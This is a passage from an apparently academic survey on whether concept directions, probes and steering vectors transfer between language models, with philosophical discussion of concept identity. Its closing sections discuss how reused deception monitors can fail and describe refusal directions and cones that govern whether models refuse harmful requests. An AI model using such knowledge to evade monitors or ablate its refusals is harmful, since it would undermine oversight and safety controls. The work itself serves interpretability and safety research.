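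Sadeghi and Becker built a family of directions that runs between these two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ gives most weight to the covariance, and a large λ brings the direction close to the mean difference. The added term also makes the matrix invertible, whereas Σ alone is not invertible when there are fewer texts than dimensions. λ is in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within the groups.

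They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. Otherwise, a direction might seem to steer better only because it disturbed the model more. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive rather than negative words.

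Probes worked best near λ = τ, where their AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, was 96–98%. It fell to 60–89% at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did.

Repeating the test at ten depths in each model also showed the gap. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the best directions for probing, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference did not steer towards truthfulness.

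Much of this would follow if behaviour responded only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The directions near the best probe had a cosine of only 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3–1.5 times as strong as pushes along the mean difference. Under this assumption, they should steer much less than the mean difference does. The assumption correctly predicted where steering would be best in all six combinations of model and concept, though it underestimated many of the effects in Gemma.

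It is less certain which direction steers best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56% when the probe used long extracts from the reviews and steering used only their openings followed by a fixed phrase. When both used the same texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma.

Gemma's mean-difference direction for truthfulness is also the clearest case of a direction that steers a model while barely detecting the concept. Its AUROC is about 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50, yet adding it still makes the model favour true answers. A researcher who chose steering directions by how well they work as probes would have discarded it.

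### Carrying both directions between model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested the transfer of two concepts across the six ordered pairs of three models, which made twelve cases. They fitted the maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts without concept labels and transferred each direction by its own rule. They then compared each transferred direction with the receiving model's own direction.

Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own probe had. For example, if the model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of that advantage has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.46, or about 0.89. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the transferred probe kept of its advantage over chance.

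The evidence for a general difference is weaker than that count suggests. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count a share of at least 80% as strong transfer and one below 50% as weak. By these criteria, only one of the twelve cases showed strong transfer for the probe and weak transfer for steering. Two showed strong transfer for both, and nine were inconclusive. The cases also overlap, because each model appears in eight of them.

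AUROC also overstates how well the probes transfer. It can't exceed 1, so a probe can lose much of the separation between the groups and still score well. When Sadeghi and Becker measured separation in standard deviations, the transferred probes kept 65–79% of it and beat steering in nine cases instead of eleven. These were all six truthfulness cases and three of the six sentiment cases.

The gap between detection and control was larger for the concept "unknown". Its direction was computed from a model's activations on factual questions that the model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. After transfer, probes for the concept kept 89–96% of their advantage over chance. On questions where the receiving model would otherwise have given an uncertain wrong answer, transferred steering directions produced only 30–79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the model's own direction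 produced.

The choice of transfer rule mattered most when one of the models was Gemma. The table shows some of the largest effects, each as a share of the effect of the receiving model's own direction.

| Transfer | Use | Correct rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama to Gemma | Probe | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment, Llama to Gemma | Probe | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma to Llama | Steering | 0.62 | −0.13 |
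| Sentiment, Gemma to Qwen | Steering | 0.81 | 0.07 |

With the wrong rule, the probes performed close to chance, and the steering directions did almost nothing or pushed slightly the wrong way. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models lack a shared concept, unless the researcher used the correct rule for that kind of direction. In other cases, the choice of rule made little difference. A truthfulness probe transferred from Gemma to Qwen kept 89% with the correct rule and 87% with the wrong one.

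Comparing the directions by angle could also have been misleading. The sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, no better than directions from randomly labelled texts. Yet they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as its own direction did. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a vector can be nearly orthogonal to it and still represent sentiment.

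### Vectors defined by their effect on the output

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared models by how their internal activations affect what they output. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Let J be the average Jacobian, over many texts, from the hidden state at one layer to the final hidden state, and let u be the vector that scores a given word at the end of the network. The word's Jacobian-lens vector, or J-lens vector, is

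v = Jᵀu

A small change δ at the layer raises the word's score by roughly vᵀδ, so among changes of the same length, one along v raises it most.

Adding a word's J-lens vector v to the activation steers the model towards that word, but v follows the transfer rule for probes because it converts a change in the activation into a score. For instance, under the map diag(2, 0.5), a J-lens vector of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), whereas an activation change of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). The most efficient steering direction in one model therefore does not always map to the most efficient one in the other.

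Murphy and Brostow applied CKA to the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words in 23 language models to see whether different models arrange these vectors alike. The average CKA across 207 pairs of models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002.

Some of this agreement comes from the output vocabulary rather than from what the layers compute. The scoring vectors alone reached a CKA of 0.64, and randomising all the layers while keeping the trained vocabulary still gave 0.57. The intermediate layers also contribute, since CKA was higher with them than without them. Late-layer CKA fell only to 0.72 after removing what word co-occurrence statistics could explain.

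They then tested whether a rotation could carry the vectors between models. They fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, across 56 ordered pairs drawn from 17 models. Where the models' widths differ, the rotation acts between matching subspaces and discards the remaining dimensions. At the middle layer they tested, adding a rotated vector made the intended word the most likely one 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector.

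A more demanding test compared the effects of steering on other words. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". In late layers, the changes that the rotated vector caused across 2,499 other words had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those caused by the receiving model's own vector. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so the rotation recovered 92% of the linear map's score. The proportion was the same in the middle layers. The 92% is a ratio of two correlations, so it doesn't mean that transferred steering was 92% as strong as native steering.

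Rescaling the axes of each model's space according to its own variances, before and after the rotation, closed most of the remaining gap and raised the late-layer correlation from 0.72 to 0.77. The models therefore seem to differ by some stretching, as in diag(2, 0.5), but not by enough to make a pure rotation fail.

Murphy and Brostow suggest that normalisation helps explain why a rotation works. Language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before each block reads it. If someone stretched the space, this rescaling would change different activations by different amounts, and the next weights could not undo it, whereas a rotation doesn't cause this problem. The angles inside one model are therefore not arbitrary. But this constraint applies to each model separately, so it can't explain why two independently trained models differ by roughly a rotation. In small image classifiers,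 replacing the normalisation with another operation also did not reduce the share of the best linear map's effect that a rotation achieved. Murphy and Brostow offer the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as a possible explanation but have not tested it.

### From language models to vision models

Murphy and Brostow also used rotations to transfer J-lens vectors from language models into models that process images. In one test, they subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in a text-only Llama model and rotated the result into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures. When they added the rotated vector to Qwen3-VL's internal representation of a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant".

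Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, such vectors changed the answer to the new object 87% of the time, while Qwen3-VL's own vectors did so 99% of the time. The effect was also local. With two dog photographs side by side, adding the vector to one half made the model report the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, so the vector was not simply forcing the word "elephant" into every answer.

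Qwen3-VL's training on paired images and text might have created the match, so Murphy and Brostow tested 19 image classifiers trained without text to assign photographs to numbered classes. They used rotations to map word vectors into these classifiers and class vectors into language models. The average effect was positive in all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model.

However, vectors transferred into the classifiers had only 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and those transferred in the other direction had 20%. Related classes shared about two-thirds of the increase in the target's score. The correspondence is real, but much of it concerns broad categories such as kinds of animal. Koepke and colleagues similarly found that vision and language models match more closely on coarse groups than on the details within them.

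### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Sadeghi and Becker conclude that models are more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be changed, while Murphy and Brostow conclude that models are converging in both what they represent and how they use those representations. The two studies' experiments differ in several ways that could produce these results even if the models behaved consistently.

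| | Sadeghi and Becker | Murphy and Brostow |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors carried | Probes and mean differences for broad concepts | J-lens vectors for single words |
| Data used to fit the map | Activations on neutral sentences | J-lens vectors of other words |
| Map | A separate linear map in each direction | One rotation |
| Standard for the main result | The receiving model's own direction | The best linear map |

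The choice of vector probably matters most. A J-lens vector comes from the model's sensitivity to a word, and the test is whether it promotes that word. A mean difference for truthfulness comes from a set of example texts, so it can also include anything else that distinguishes true answers from false ones in that set. Since J-lens vectors follow the probe rule, their success also fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probes transfer well.

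The studies differ in how closely the data used to fit their maps resembled the test data. Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotation on thousands of vectors of the same kind as those they later transferred. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on new neutral sentences, but only 13–47% on texts about the concepts. Some of the loss in steering may therefore come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models.

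One of Murphy and Brostow's smaller experiments is much closer to Sadeghi and Becker's. They computed mean-difference vectors for seven personality traits in four chat models and transferred them between the models using a rotation fitted on activations for isolated words. The transferred vectors had on average 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own. Sadeghi and Becker's average is about 58% for the truthfulness cases and about 66% for all twelve cases. The two studies' results nearly agree when the vectors are similar and are compared with the same standard.

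Neither study shows how much of the remaining loss is due to the map. Sadeghi and Becker tried a rotation for probes, and it worked about as well as the probe rule in ten of twelve cases. The exceptions were sentiment probes transferred to Gemma, where the rotation kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for the probe rule. They never used the rotation for steering. Murphy and Brostow compared rotations with other linear maps for steering, but they did not compare probes and steering directions for the same concept.

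A decisive experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers would use the same models throughout and transfer a probe, a mean difference and a J-lens vector for each concept, using both a rotation and separate linear maps. They would fit every map on neutral sentences, on isolated words and on texts about other concepts, then measure detection and steering in the receiving model while holding side effects at a fixed level. They would also need a second direction computed in the receiving model from different texts about the same concept, because even two directions from one model may not steer equally well.

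If steering caught up with detection once the maps were fitted on more relevant texts, the maps would explain the gap. If steering still performed much worse than the second native direction with every map, while detection did not, that would be good evidence that the models encode the concept similarly but use it differently. If one rotation transferred both kinds of direction as well as the separate maps did, the distinction between the two transfer rules would matter little for those models.

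## Should interchangeability define concept identity or only count as evidence for it?

Even if a transferred direction detected and controlled a concept perfectly in another model, people could disagree about what the result means. On the defining view, being the same concept just means being interchangeable. On the evidence view, sameness lies in something else, such as what the two features represent, and a successful swap is only evidence of it. On the pluralist view, "the same concept" covers several relations, and which one matters depends on what we want to do.

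### Substitution in logic

Leibniz and Frege provide a precedent for defining identity by interchangeability. Leibniz held that two terms are the same if either can replace the other in any statement without changing whether it is true, and Frege adopted this as his definition of identity in 1884. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, so "the morning star is a planet" stays true if we replace "the morning star" with "the evening star".

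Frege later pointed out that such swaps fail in some sentences. For example, someone can believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is. He concluded that a term has both a reference, which is the thing it refers to, and a sense, which is a way of presenting that thing.

Quine pointed out in 1951 that two terms can be interchangeable in plain factual statements without meaning the same thing. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals, so swapping them doesn't change whether such a statement is true. The word "necessarily" distinguishes them, since a creature with a heart necessarily has a heart but doesn't necessarily have kidneys. Quine objected that we can't understand "necessarily" in this use without already understanding sameness of meaning, which is what the test was supposed to explain.

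So substitution gives a definite answer only once we say which contexts count. Units a and b in the toy threat-scoring network are like Quine's two phrases, since same-input swaps don't distinguish them. Different-input swaps do, because they test what would happen if the value were different, much as adding "necessarily" roughly does for Quine's phrases.

### Roles and positions

Functional-role theories of meaning are a natural basis for the view that interchangeability defines concept identity. Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that, on these theories, the concept "dog" gets its meaning from the inferences that lead to it, such as from seeing a brown furry object, and from the conclusions it leads to, such as that the thing might bite. Two internal states with exactly the same role would be interchangeable. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in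 Natural Language Processing* that several researchers have proposed such theories for language models.

The main objection, which Fodor and Lepore pressed in 1992, concerns holism. If every inference contributes to a concept's meaning, a change in any belief changes all of a person's concepts. Someone who learned that chocolate is bad for dogs would no longer have the same concept of a dog, and no two people would share any concept. The same problem arises for neural networks, because one more training step changes almost every weight and so slightly changes the role of almost every feature.

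Shea reports that philosophers have struggled to find a set of inferences that is necessary for having a concept, common to most people who have it, and detailed enough to distinguish it from other concepts. This makes it hard to defend the obvious reply that only some inferences matter.

Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content depends on its position among other states. For example, a representation of a face would pick out a particular person by its similarity to representations of other faces. Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could compare positions in two brains whose spaces have different dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered by comparing distances between activations instead of the axes. They found similar hidden layers in networks that had learned the same categories, even when the networks had different input encodings and numbers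 of hidden units. RSA and CKA use the same idea.

Distances alone don't always determine which state is which. If four concepts sit at the corners of a square, a quarter turn moves each one to its neighbour's place without changing any distance. Shea also considers structural correspondence too easy to satisfy by itself, although he keeps it as part of his own theory.

### Cause and use

Shea's theory requires a representation to have a link to the world and a use inside the system. In Egan's restatement, an internal state is a representation if it correlates or structurally corresponds with features of the environment that are relevant to a task, and if the system performs the task by processing that state according to an algorithm. Neuroscientists often make a similar assumption. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) write that calling neural activity a representation implies that downstream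 neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behaviour.

Harding turns the three conditions described in the first section (information, use and the possibility of error) into tests. A successful probe shows that the activation carries information about the property. To test for use, a researcher removes that information from the activation, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the system gets worse at its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates the test for error as a patch, in which a researcher copies the information from an input that has the property into one that lacks it and checks whether the model now treats the second input as having it.

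Because that patch is an interchange intervention, swaps provide evidence about use and error on Harding's account, while probes provide evidence about information. This favours the view that interchangeability is only evidence of concept identity, though not completely, because use is part of what makes something a representation on these accounts. A swap therefore tests one component of sameness directly.

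### Relative to what?

Whether two features are interchangeable depends on the task, the permitted alignment maps and the set of interventions. Harding deliberately ties representation to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general, which limits what they can explain. The choice of maps also matters, because almost any network can appear to implement almost any algorithm if arbitrary nonlinear maps are allowed.

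The dependence on interventions is less obvious. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that when two methods extract different concepts from the same activations, one intervention on a concept can change the activation in two different ways. Suppose one method describes an activation (x, y) by x and y, and another describes it by x and y − x. Both include the concept x. Starting from (0, 0), someone sets x to 1 and holds the other concept fixed. Under the first description, y stays at 0, so the activation becomes (1, 0). Under the second, y − x stays at 0, so the activation becomes (1, 1). If the network's output is y, the intervention raises the output from 0 to 1 under the second description but doesn't change it under the first.

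Harding discusses the same difficulty in BERT, using the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where BERT should prefer "waves" to "wave". To test whether BERT uses information about whether each noun is singular or plural, a researcher must remove that information without disturbing the grammatical structure, but one activation may carry both.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. In their terms, evidence identifies only an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available interactions can't tell apart. They recommend that researchers specify this class, along with the quantity they want to measure and the interventions they allow.

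The results depend on such choices, but they aren't arbitrary. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, make a similar point in a debate about consciousness. Engineers choose to call a certain voltage "1", but whether that voltage opens a gate is a fact about the device. In the same way, once researchers fix the task, the maps and the interventions, the network determines which swaps succeed. The defining view can therefore give an objective meaning to "interchangeable for this task, with these maps and interventions", but it gives no meaning to "the same concept" without those qualifications.

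### Tolerance

Real swaps are rarely perfect, so researchers have to decide how much loss to accept. Suppose that replacing a feature in model A with its counterpart from model B lowers accuracy by 3 points, the same swap between B and C lowers it by 3, and the swap between A and C lowers it by 6. With a limit of 5 points, A and B share the concept and so do B and C, but A and C don't. Identity can't work this way, because if A's concept is B's and B's is C's, then A's must be C's.

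The difference between the same concept and a similar one matters for reasoning. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) repeats an example from Fodor and Pylyshyn. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "rabbits" stands for the same concept both times, not just a similar one.

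One response is to require exact interchangeability, which is transitive because two perfect conversions combine into a third. But Chen, Zhou and Yan observe in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) that exactly equivalent features hardly exist in practice. Another response is to count all features in an unbroken chain as the same concept. In a chain of 20 models with 3 points between neighbours, the two ends could be 57 points apart and still count as sharing a concept.

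A better response is to look for a gap in the data. Suppose swapping between any two models loses either at most 5 points or more than 10, and the loss for A–C is never more than the losses for A–B and B–C combined. If A–B and B–C each lose at most 5 points, A–C loses at most 10, and since no pair falls between 5 and 10, it loses at most 5. Interchangeability is then transitive, and the models fall into separate groups. Whether such gaps exist is an empirical question, and Sun and Toneva's results are not encouraging because different sorting algorithms got intermediate scores.

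*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) treats sameness between agents as a matter of degree and allows it to be asymmetric, because translating from A to B may lose more than translating from B to A. This is a reasonable way to measure similarity, but it gives up the idea that interchangeability defines identity. Treating interchangeability only as evidence avoids this problem, because the evidence can be strong that A's concept matches B's and that B's matches C's, but weak that A's matches C's.

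### Different causes, the same role

A definition based only on what a feature does can ignore what activates it. Suppose two networks distinguish tomatoes from cucumbers. In one, a unit c is 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and the output is 3c. In the other, a unit s is 1 for round objects and 0 for others, and the output is 3s. Copying a value of 1 from either unit into the other raises the output from 0 to 3, the same effect that value has in its original network. All four kinds of swap between and within the networks succeed, so under this definition the colour detector and the shape detector count as one concept.

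Testing more inputs doesn't help if success only means reproducing the sender's output. On a red chilli, c is 1, and copying it into the shape network makes that network output 3, as the colour network did. The swap fails only if the researcher also predicts its result from a property of the source input. If the hypothesis is that the value stands for "round", then copying the value from a long red chilli should produce 0 rather than 3. This is also why the stitching experiments with coloured digits could succeed between networks that relied on different cues.

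A defender of the defining view could accept the result. One person may recognise tomatoes mostly by colour and another by shape, but we would usually say that both have the concept of a tomato. Shea describes theories on which a state's content depends mainly on how later parts of the system use it, and such theories could treat the two units as different ways of detecting the same thing. In Frege's terms, the units would have the same reference but different senses. But we would need to know how the senses differ to predict what the networks will do with a green tomato.

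Judging features only by their effects can also lead us to count many features within one model as the same concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner of 800 orthogonal vectors that steer a model towards writing code. We can't determine from their similar effects whether the model represents one concept in many ways or the result reflects weaknesses in the method.

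### What counts as intervening on a concept?

When a swap fails, a researcher can always say it disturbed something besides the concept. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia thinks a quantity A causes a quantity B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A's distribution changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until A's distribution stays the same, and she takes this as proof that she was right.

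Since she would have rejected any other outcome, the experiment couldn't have counted against her. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version. If an action counts as an intervention exactly when it has the effects that the model predicts for that intervention, then every causal model that fits the ordinary data will pass every experiment. They also prove that four reasonable-looking rules together lead to this circular position, at least for actions that have some effect:

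- An action with the predicted effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
- An action that creates dependencies the model rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

To avoid this problem, we have to give up at least one rule. For example, we could accept only "perfect" interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. If no perfect intervention could explain an action's results, those results would then refute the model, even if a more complicated intervention could explain them.

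Methods such as DAS risk the same circularity, because they search for the subspace in which swaps produce the predicted outputs. If researchers respond to every failure by assuming they haven't isolated the concept yet and searching again, no result can show that the concept is absent. They can avoid this in practice by fixing the procedure and the map in advance, then testing them on new inputs. A swap then counts as an intervention on the concept because of how the researchers made it, regardless of its effect on the output. Defining interventions this way means giving up the first of the four rules.

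A definition of concept identity based on interchangeability still depends on the researchers' choices. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that falsifying a causal model always depends on assumptions about which actions count as interventions. Interchangeability can therefore avoid circularity, but only relative to a stated procedure.

### A two-sided criterion

The colour and shape example suggests a stricter criterion, that two features count as the same concept if they have both the same activating conditions and the same effects. Researchers would check the activating conditions with inputs on which possible causes, such as colour and shape, vary independently. They would check the effects by swapping the features within and between the networks.

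Matching activating conditions don't guarantee matching effects, or the reverse. Units a and b have the same activating conditions but different effects, while c and s have the same effects but different activating conditions.

Chen, Zhou and Yan use a practical version for units in one layer. They define the distance between units m and n as

D = ‖in_m − in_n‖² + ‖out_m − out_n‖²

where "in" stands for a unit's incoming weights and "out" for its outgoing weights. If a and b have identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 3 and 0, then D = 0 + 9 = 9, so they don't match. Chen, Zhou and Yan merged units with small distances and found that they could shrink image classifiers with little effect on performance.

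But a large distance doesn't prove that two units differ. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and another has 2 and 1. For any positive input x, both contribute 2x to the next layer, but the distance D between them is 1 + 1 = 2. A good version of the criterion therefore has to allow for changes of scale.

The activation condition can also be too strict. Shea discusses a person who mistakes an odd-looking fox for a dog. If one network's dog detector makes this mistake and another's doesn't, their activating conditions differ, so the criterion would deny that they share a concept. We could say that the first detector represents "dog or odd-looking fox", but then nothing it did would count as misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests a more natural description. If an algorithm describes a network almost perfectly,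 we can say that the network misrepresents the few inputs on which the two disagree.

Allowing a few errors reintroduces a tolerance, so interchangeability is again not transitive. The two-sided criterion therefore corrects the most serious omission in the view that interchangeability defines concept identity, but it still doesn't define identity. It works better as a demanding standard of evidence, with its task, maps, interventions and tolerances specified.

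That leaves the evidence view and the pluralist view, which are compatible. On Shea's and Harding's accounts, swaps are evidence about how a representation is used, while other purposes call for other kinds of sameness. Reusing a probe requires the same readable information in both models, while reusing a steering vector requires the same effects. Pluralism risks giving every measure its own kind of sameness. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that research on neural similarity already has too many competing methods. Pluralists therefore need to say which conclusions follow from each test.

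### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick's experiment shows why it matters in practice whether interchangeability defines concept identity or only counts as evidence for it. They turned requirements from Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts into four unit tests, small pass-or-fail checks like those programmers run on code. They ran these on five image models using 18 invented classes, each combining a layout, a shape and an edge style. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges.

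| Test | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The label follows the visual features that define the class | About 98% correct on the standard images |
| Token of a type | A detector for "vertical" also works on classes it wasn't trained on | Passed, with about 75% accuracy in the hardest setting |
| Modular | Removing the layout leaves the shape and edge style readable | Largely passed |
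| Causal | Removing the layout leaves the classifier guessing about layout | Failed by all five models |

In the causal test, the classifier still identified the layout far more often than chance. The models may represent "horizontal oval" as a separate unit, in addition to "horizontal" and "oval", and the classifier may use only the combined version. Alternatively, the method for removing concepts may not have removed enough. It deleted only the most informative linear direction, and when Lovering and Pavlick deleted more directions, accuracy fell for every concept.

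The result of an interchangeability test depends on the method used to remove a feature as well as on the network, so a network that fails might pass with a better method. If interchangeability is only evidence of concept identity, the failure is ordinary measurement error. If it defines concept identity, the network could gain a concept when the method improves, even though the network itself hasn't changed. A defender of the definition could appeal to the best possible intervention instead of the available one, but nobody would know when they had found it.

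### Which criterion implies which?

The table uses examples from earlier sections. Model A has a large topic feature that doesn't affect the model's output and a small causal feature that determines the output. Each row assumes that researchers apply both criteria to the same inputs.

| If this is true | Does this follow? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A linear map predicts the receiver's activations perfectly | A stitch works | Yes. The receiver gets the activations it would have computed itself. |
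| A stitch works | A linear map predicts the receiver's activations | No. A sender with only model A's causal feature gives perfect outputs but predicts about 1% of model A's variance. |
| CKA is exactly 1 | A stitch works | Yes. The layers differ only by a shift, a rotation and a change of scale, apart from unused dimensions. |
| CKA is above 0.999 | A stitch works | No. A sender with only model A's topic feature fails. |
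| Stitches work in both directions | CKA is high | No. Exchanging the scales of model A's two features lowers CKA to 0.02, but a linear map can reverse the change. |
| Two features correlate perfectly | Both pass different-input swaps | No. Unit b in the threat network has no effect. |
| Swaps work within and between two networks | The features have the same activating conditions | No. The colour and shape detectors pass all the swaps. |
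| Two units in one layer have the same activations and outgoing weights | Swapping either has the same effect | Yes. Later layers receive the same change. |
| Two directions have the same steering effect | The directions are similar | No. Many orthogonal vectors can steer a model towards writing code. |
| Two networks give the same outputs | Their hidden layers have similar geometry | No. Later weights can undo a distortion of the hidden layer. |

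The positive answers about prediction and CKA require a perfect score.

### Ordering the evidence

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, divide claims about features into six levels. They study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and their levels describe one feature or set of features in one network. The last column applies the levels to matches between two models.

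| Level | Claim | Evidence that would support a match |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | The activation carries some information about the feature | A probe beats a baseline in each model |
| L2, accessibility | A stated type of decoder can recover the feature accurately | Probes of the same type reach a stated accuracy in both models |
| L3, identification | Researchers can recover the feature's own direction | The matched directions reappear when researchers retrain the dictionaries |
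| L4, functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour | A stitch preserves the receiver's behaviour |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Swaps work in both directions, and checks confirm the pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to | One explanation predicts new swaps in both models, including changes in intermediate layers |

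CKA has no place of its own in this table because it compares whole layers.

The result can depend on the type of decoder used in L2. In an example from the survey, a single unit stores two independent features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder that treats positive values as f₁ and negative values as f₂ is wrong only when both features are active. It recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% if p is 0.05. No linear decoder can recover more than 50%, however rare the features are. If one model stored two features in one unit this way and another gave each its own unit, linear probes would wrongly suggest that the first model lacked them.

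Shi, Li and colleagues emphasise that meeting one level doesn't necessarily imply meeting those before it. A decoder may recover a feature's values even if nobody can identify its direction uniquely, which gives L2 without L3. A replacement can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation, which gives L4 without L6. Their survey also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Good scores on those evaluations are therefore weak support for L3.

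L5 requires a swap to succeed through the claimed pathway. A successful swap alone isn't enough, as the illusory MLP direction in GPT-2 small shows.

The two-sided criterion requires at least L2 and L5 in both models, and meeting one does not make up for failing the other. Unit b meets only L2, while Gemma's mean-difference direction for truthfulness steers the model but barely detects the concept.

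## What does each criterion imply for finding shared safety-relevant concepts?

Most safety work doesn't have to meet the full two-sided criterion. A monitor reused on a second model only has to detect the same cases in both models, and a reused steering vector only has to have the same effect. Claiming that two models share a concept such as deception requires both conditions to hold on inputs where the concept appears without its usual correlates, or the correlates appear without the concept.

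### Which errors matter for which use?

If a feature encodes whether a model's own answer is deceptive but has no effect on the output, it fails an interchange test, as unit b did in the threat-scoring network. This is the right result for steering, because changing the feature wouldn't change the model's behavior, but the wrong one for monitoring, because the feature could still be used to detect deception.

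The first table shows how each test can wrongly suggest that a feature in model A has a counterpart in model B.

| Test | Reusing a monitor | Reusing a steering vector | Claiming a shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Both features follow a cue that is missing in later use | B never uses its feature | Deception always occurred with some other property |
| CKA | Large topic features match, but B lacks the small one that the monitor reads | B's later layers respond differently | The models agree only on broad categories |
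| Stitching | The task doesn't need the information that the monitor reads | The stitch never tested an activation that someone had pushed | The models rely on different cues |
| Interchange | The direction has the right effect but barely detects the concept | A push stronger than any swap has other effects | Different causes have the same effect |
| Feature matching | A shared unit fired because of A's activation alone | Only A uses the matched unit | Both units represent a correlate of the concept |

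The second shows how each can wrongly suggest that there is no counterpart.

| Test | Reusing a monitor | Reusing a steering vector | Claiming a shared concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | B spreads the concept over several units | The features respond to different inputs but act alike | One model misjudges a few odd cases |
| CKA | B stores the same information at another scale | Other features differ, but this one doesn't | Unrelated features dominate the score |
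| Stitching | B lacks something else that the later layers need | The same | Training missed a map that would have worked |
| Interchange | B carries the information without using it | A backup component hides the effect | One model recomputes the concept at every token |
| Feature matching | Two dictionaries divide a shared subspace differently | Dissimilar decoder vectors steer alike | One model splits the concept into several units |

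A false match is also more serious than a false mismatch, because it can leave a team with a monitor that misses deception in B. A false mismatch only leads the team to train a new probe.

### One behaviour, several refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues (2024) concluded that a single direction largely determines whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several such directions in the same model. They trained each direction so that moving the activation along it would steadily change the probability of refusal, and interfering with it would leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for cones in which every direction affects refusal. A cone is a set of directions of the form c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … with no negative coefficients. They found cones of up to five dimensions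 in all the models they tested.

The directions in a cone could still belong to one mechanism. Being perpendicular doesn't rule this out. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the standard refusal direction, later layers expressed the standard direction less strongly too, and the same happened the other way round. They therefore defined a stricter relation, representational independence. Two directions u and v are representationally independent in a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

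cos(x, u) = cos(x₋ᵥ, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵤ, v)

Here x is the ordinary activation, and x₋ᵥ is the activation at the same layer when researchers ablate v at that layer and the earlier ones. In other words, ablating one direction doesn't change how strongly the activation expresses the other.

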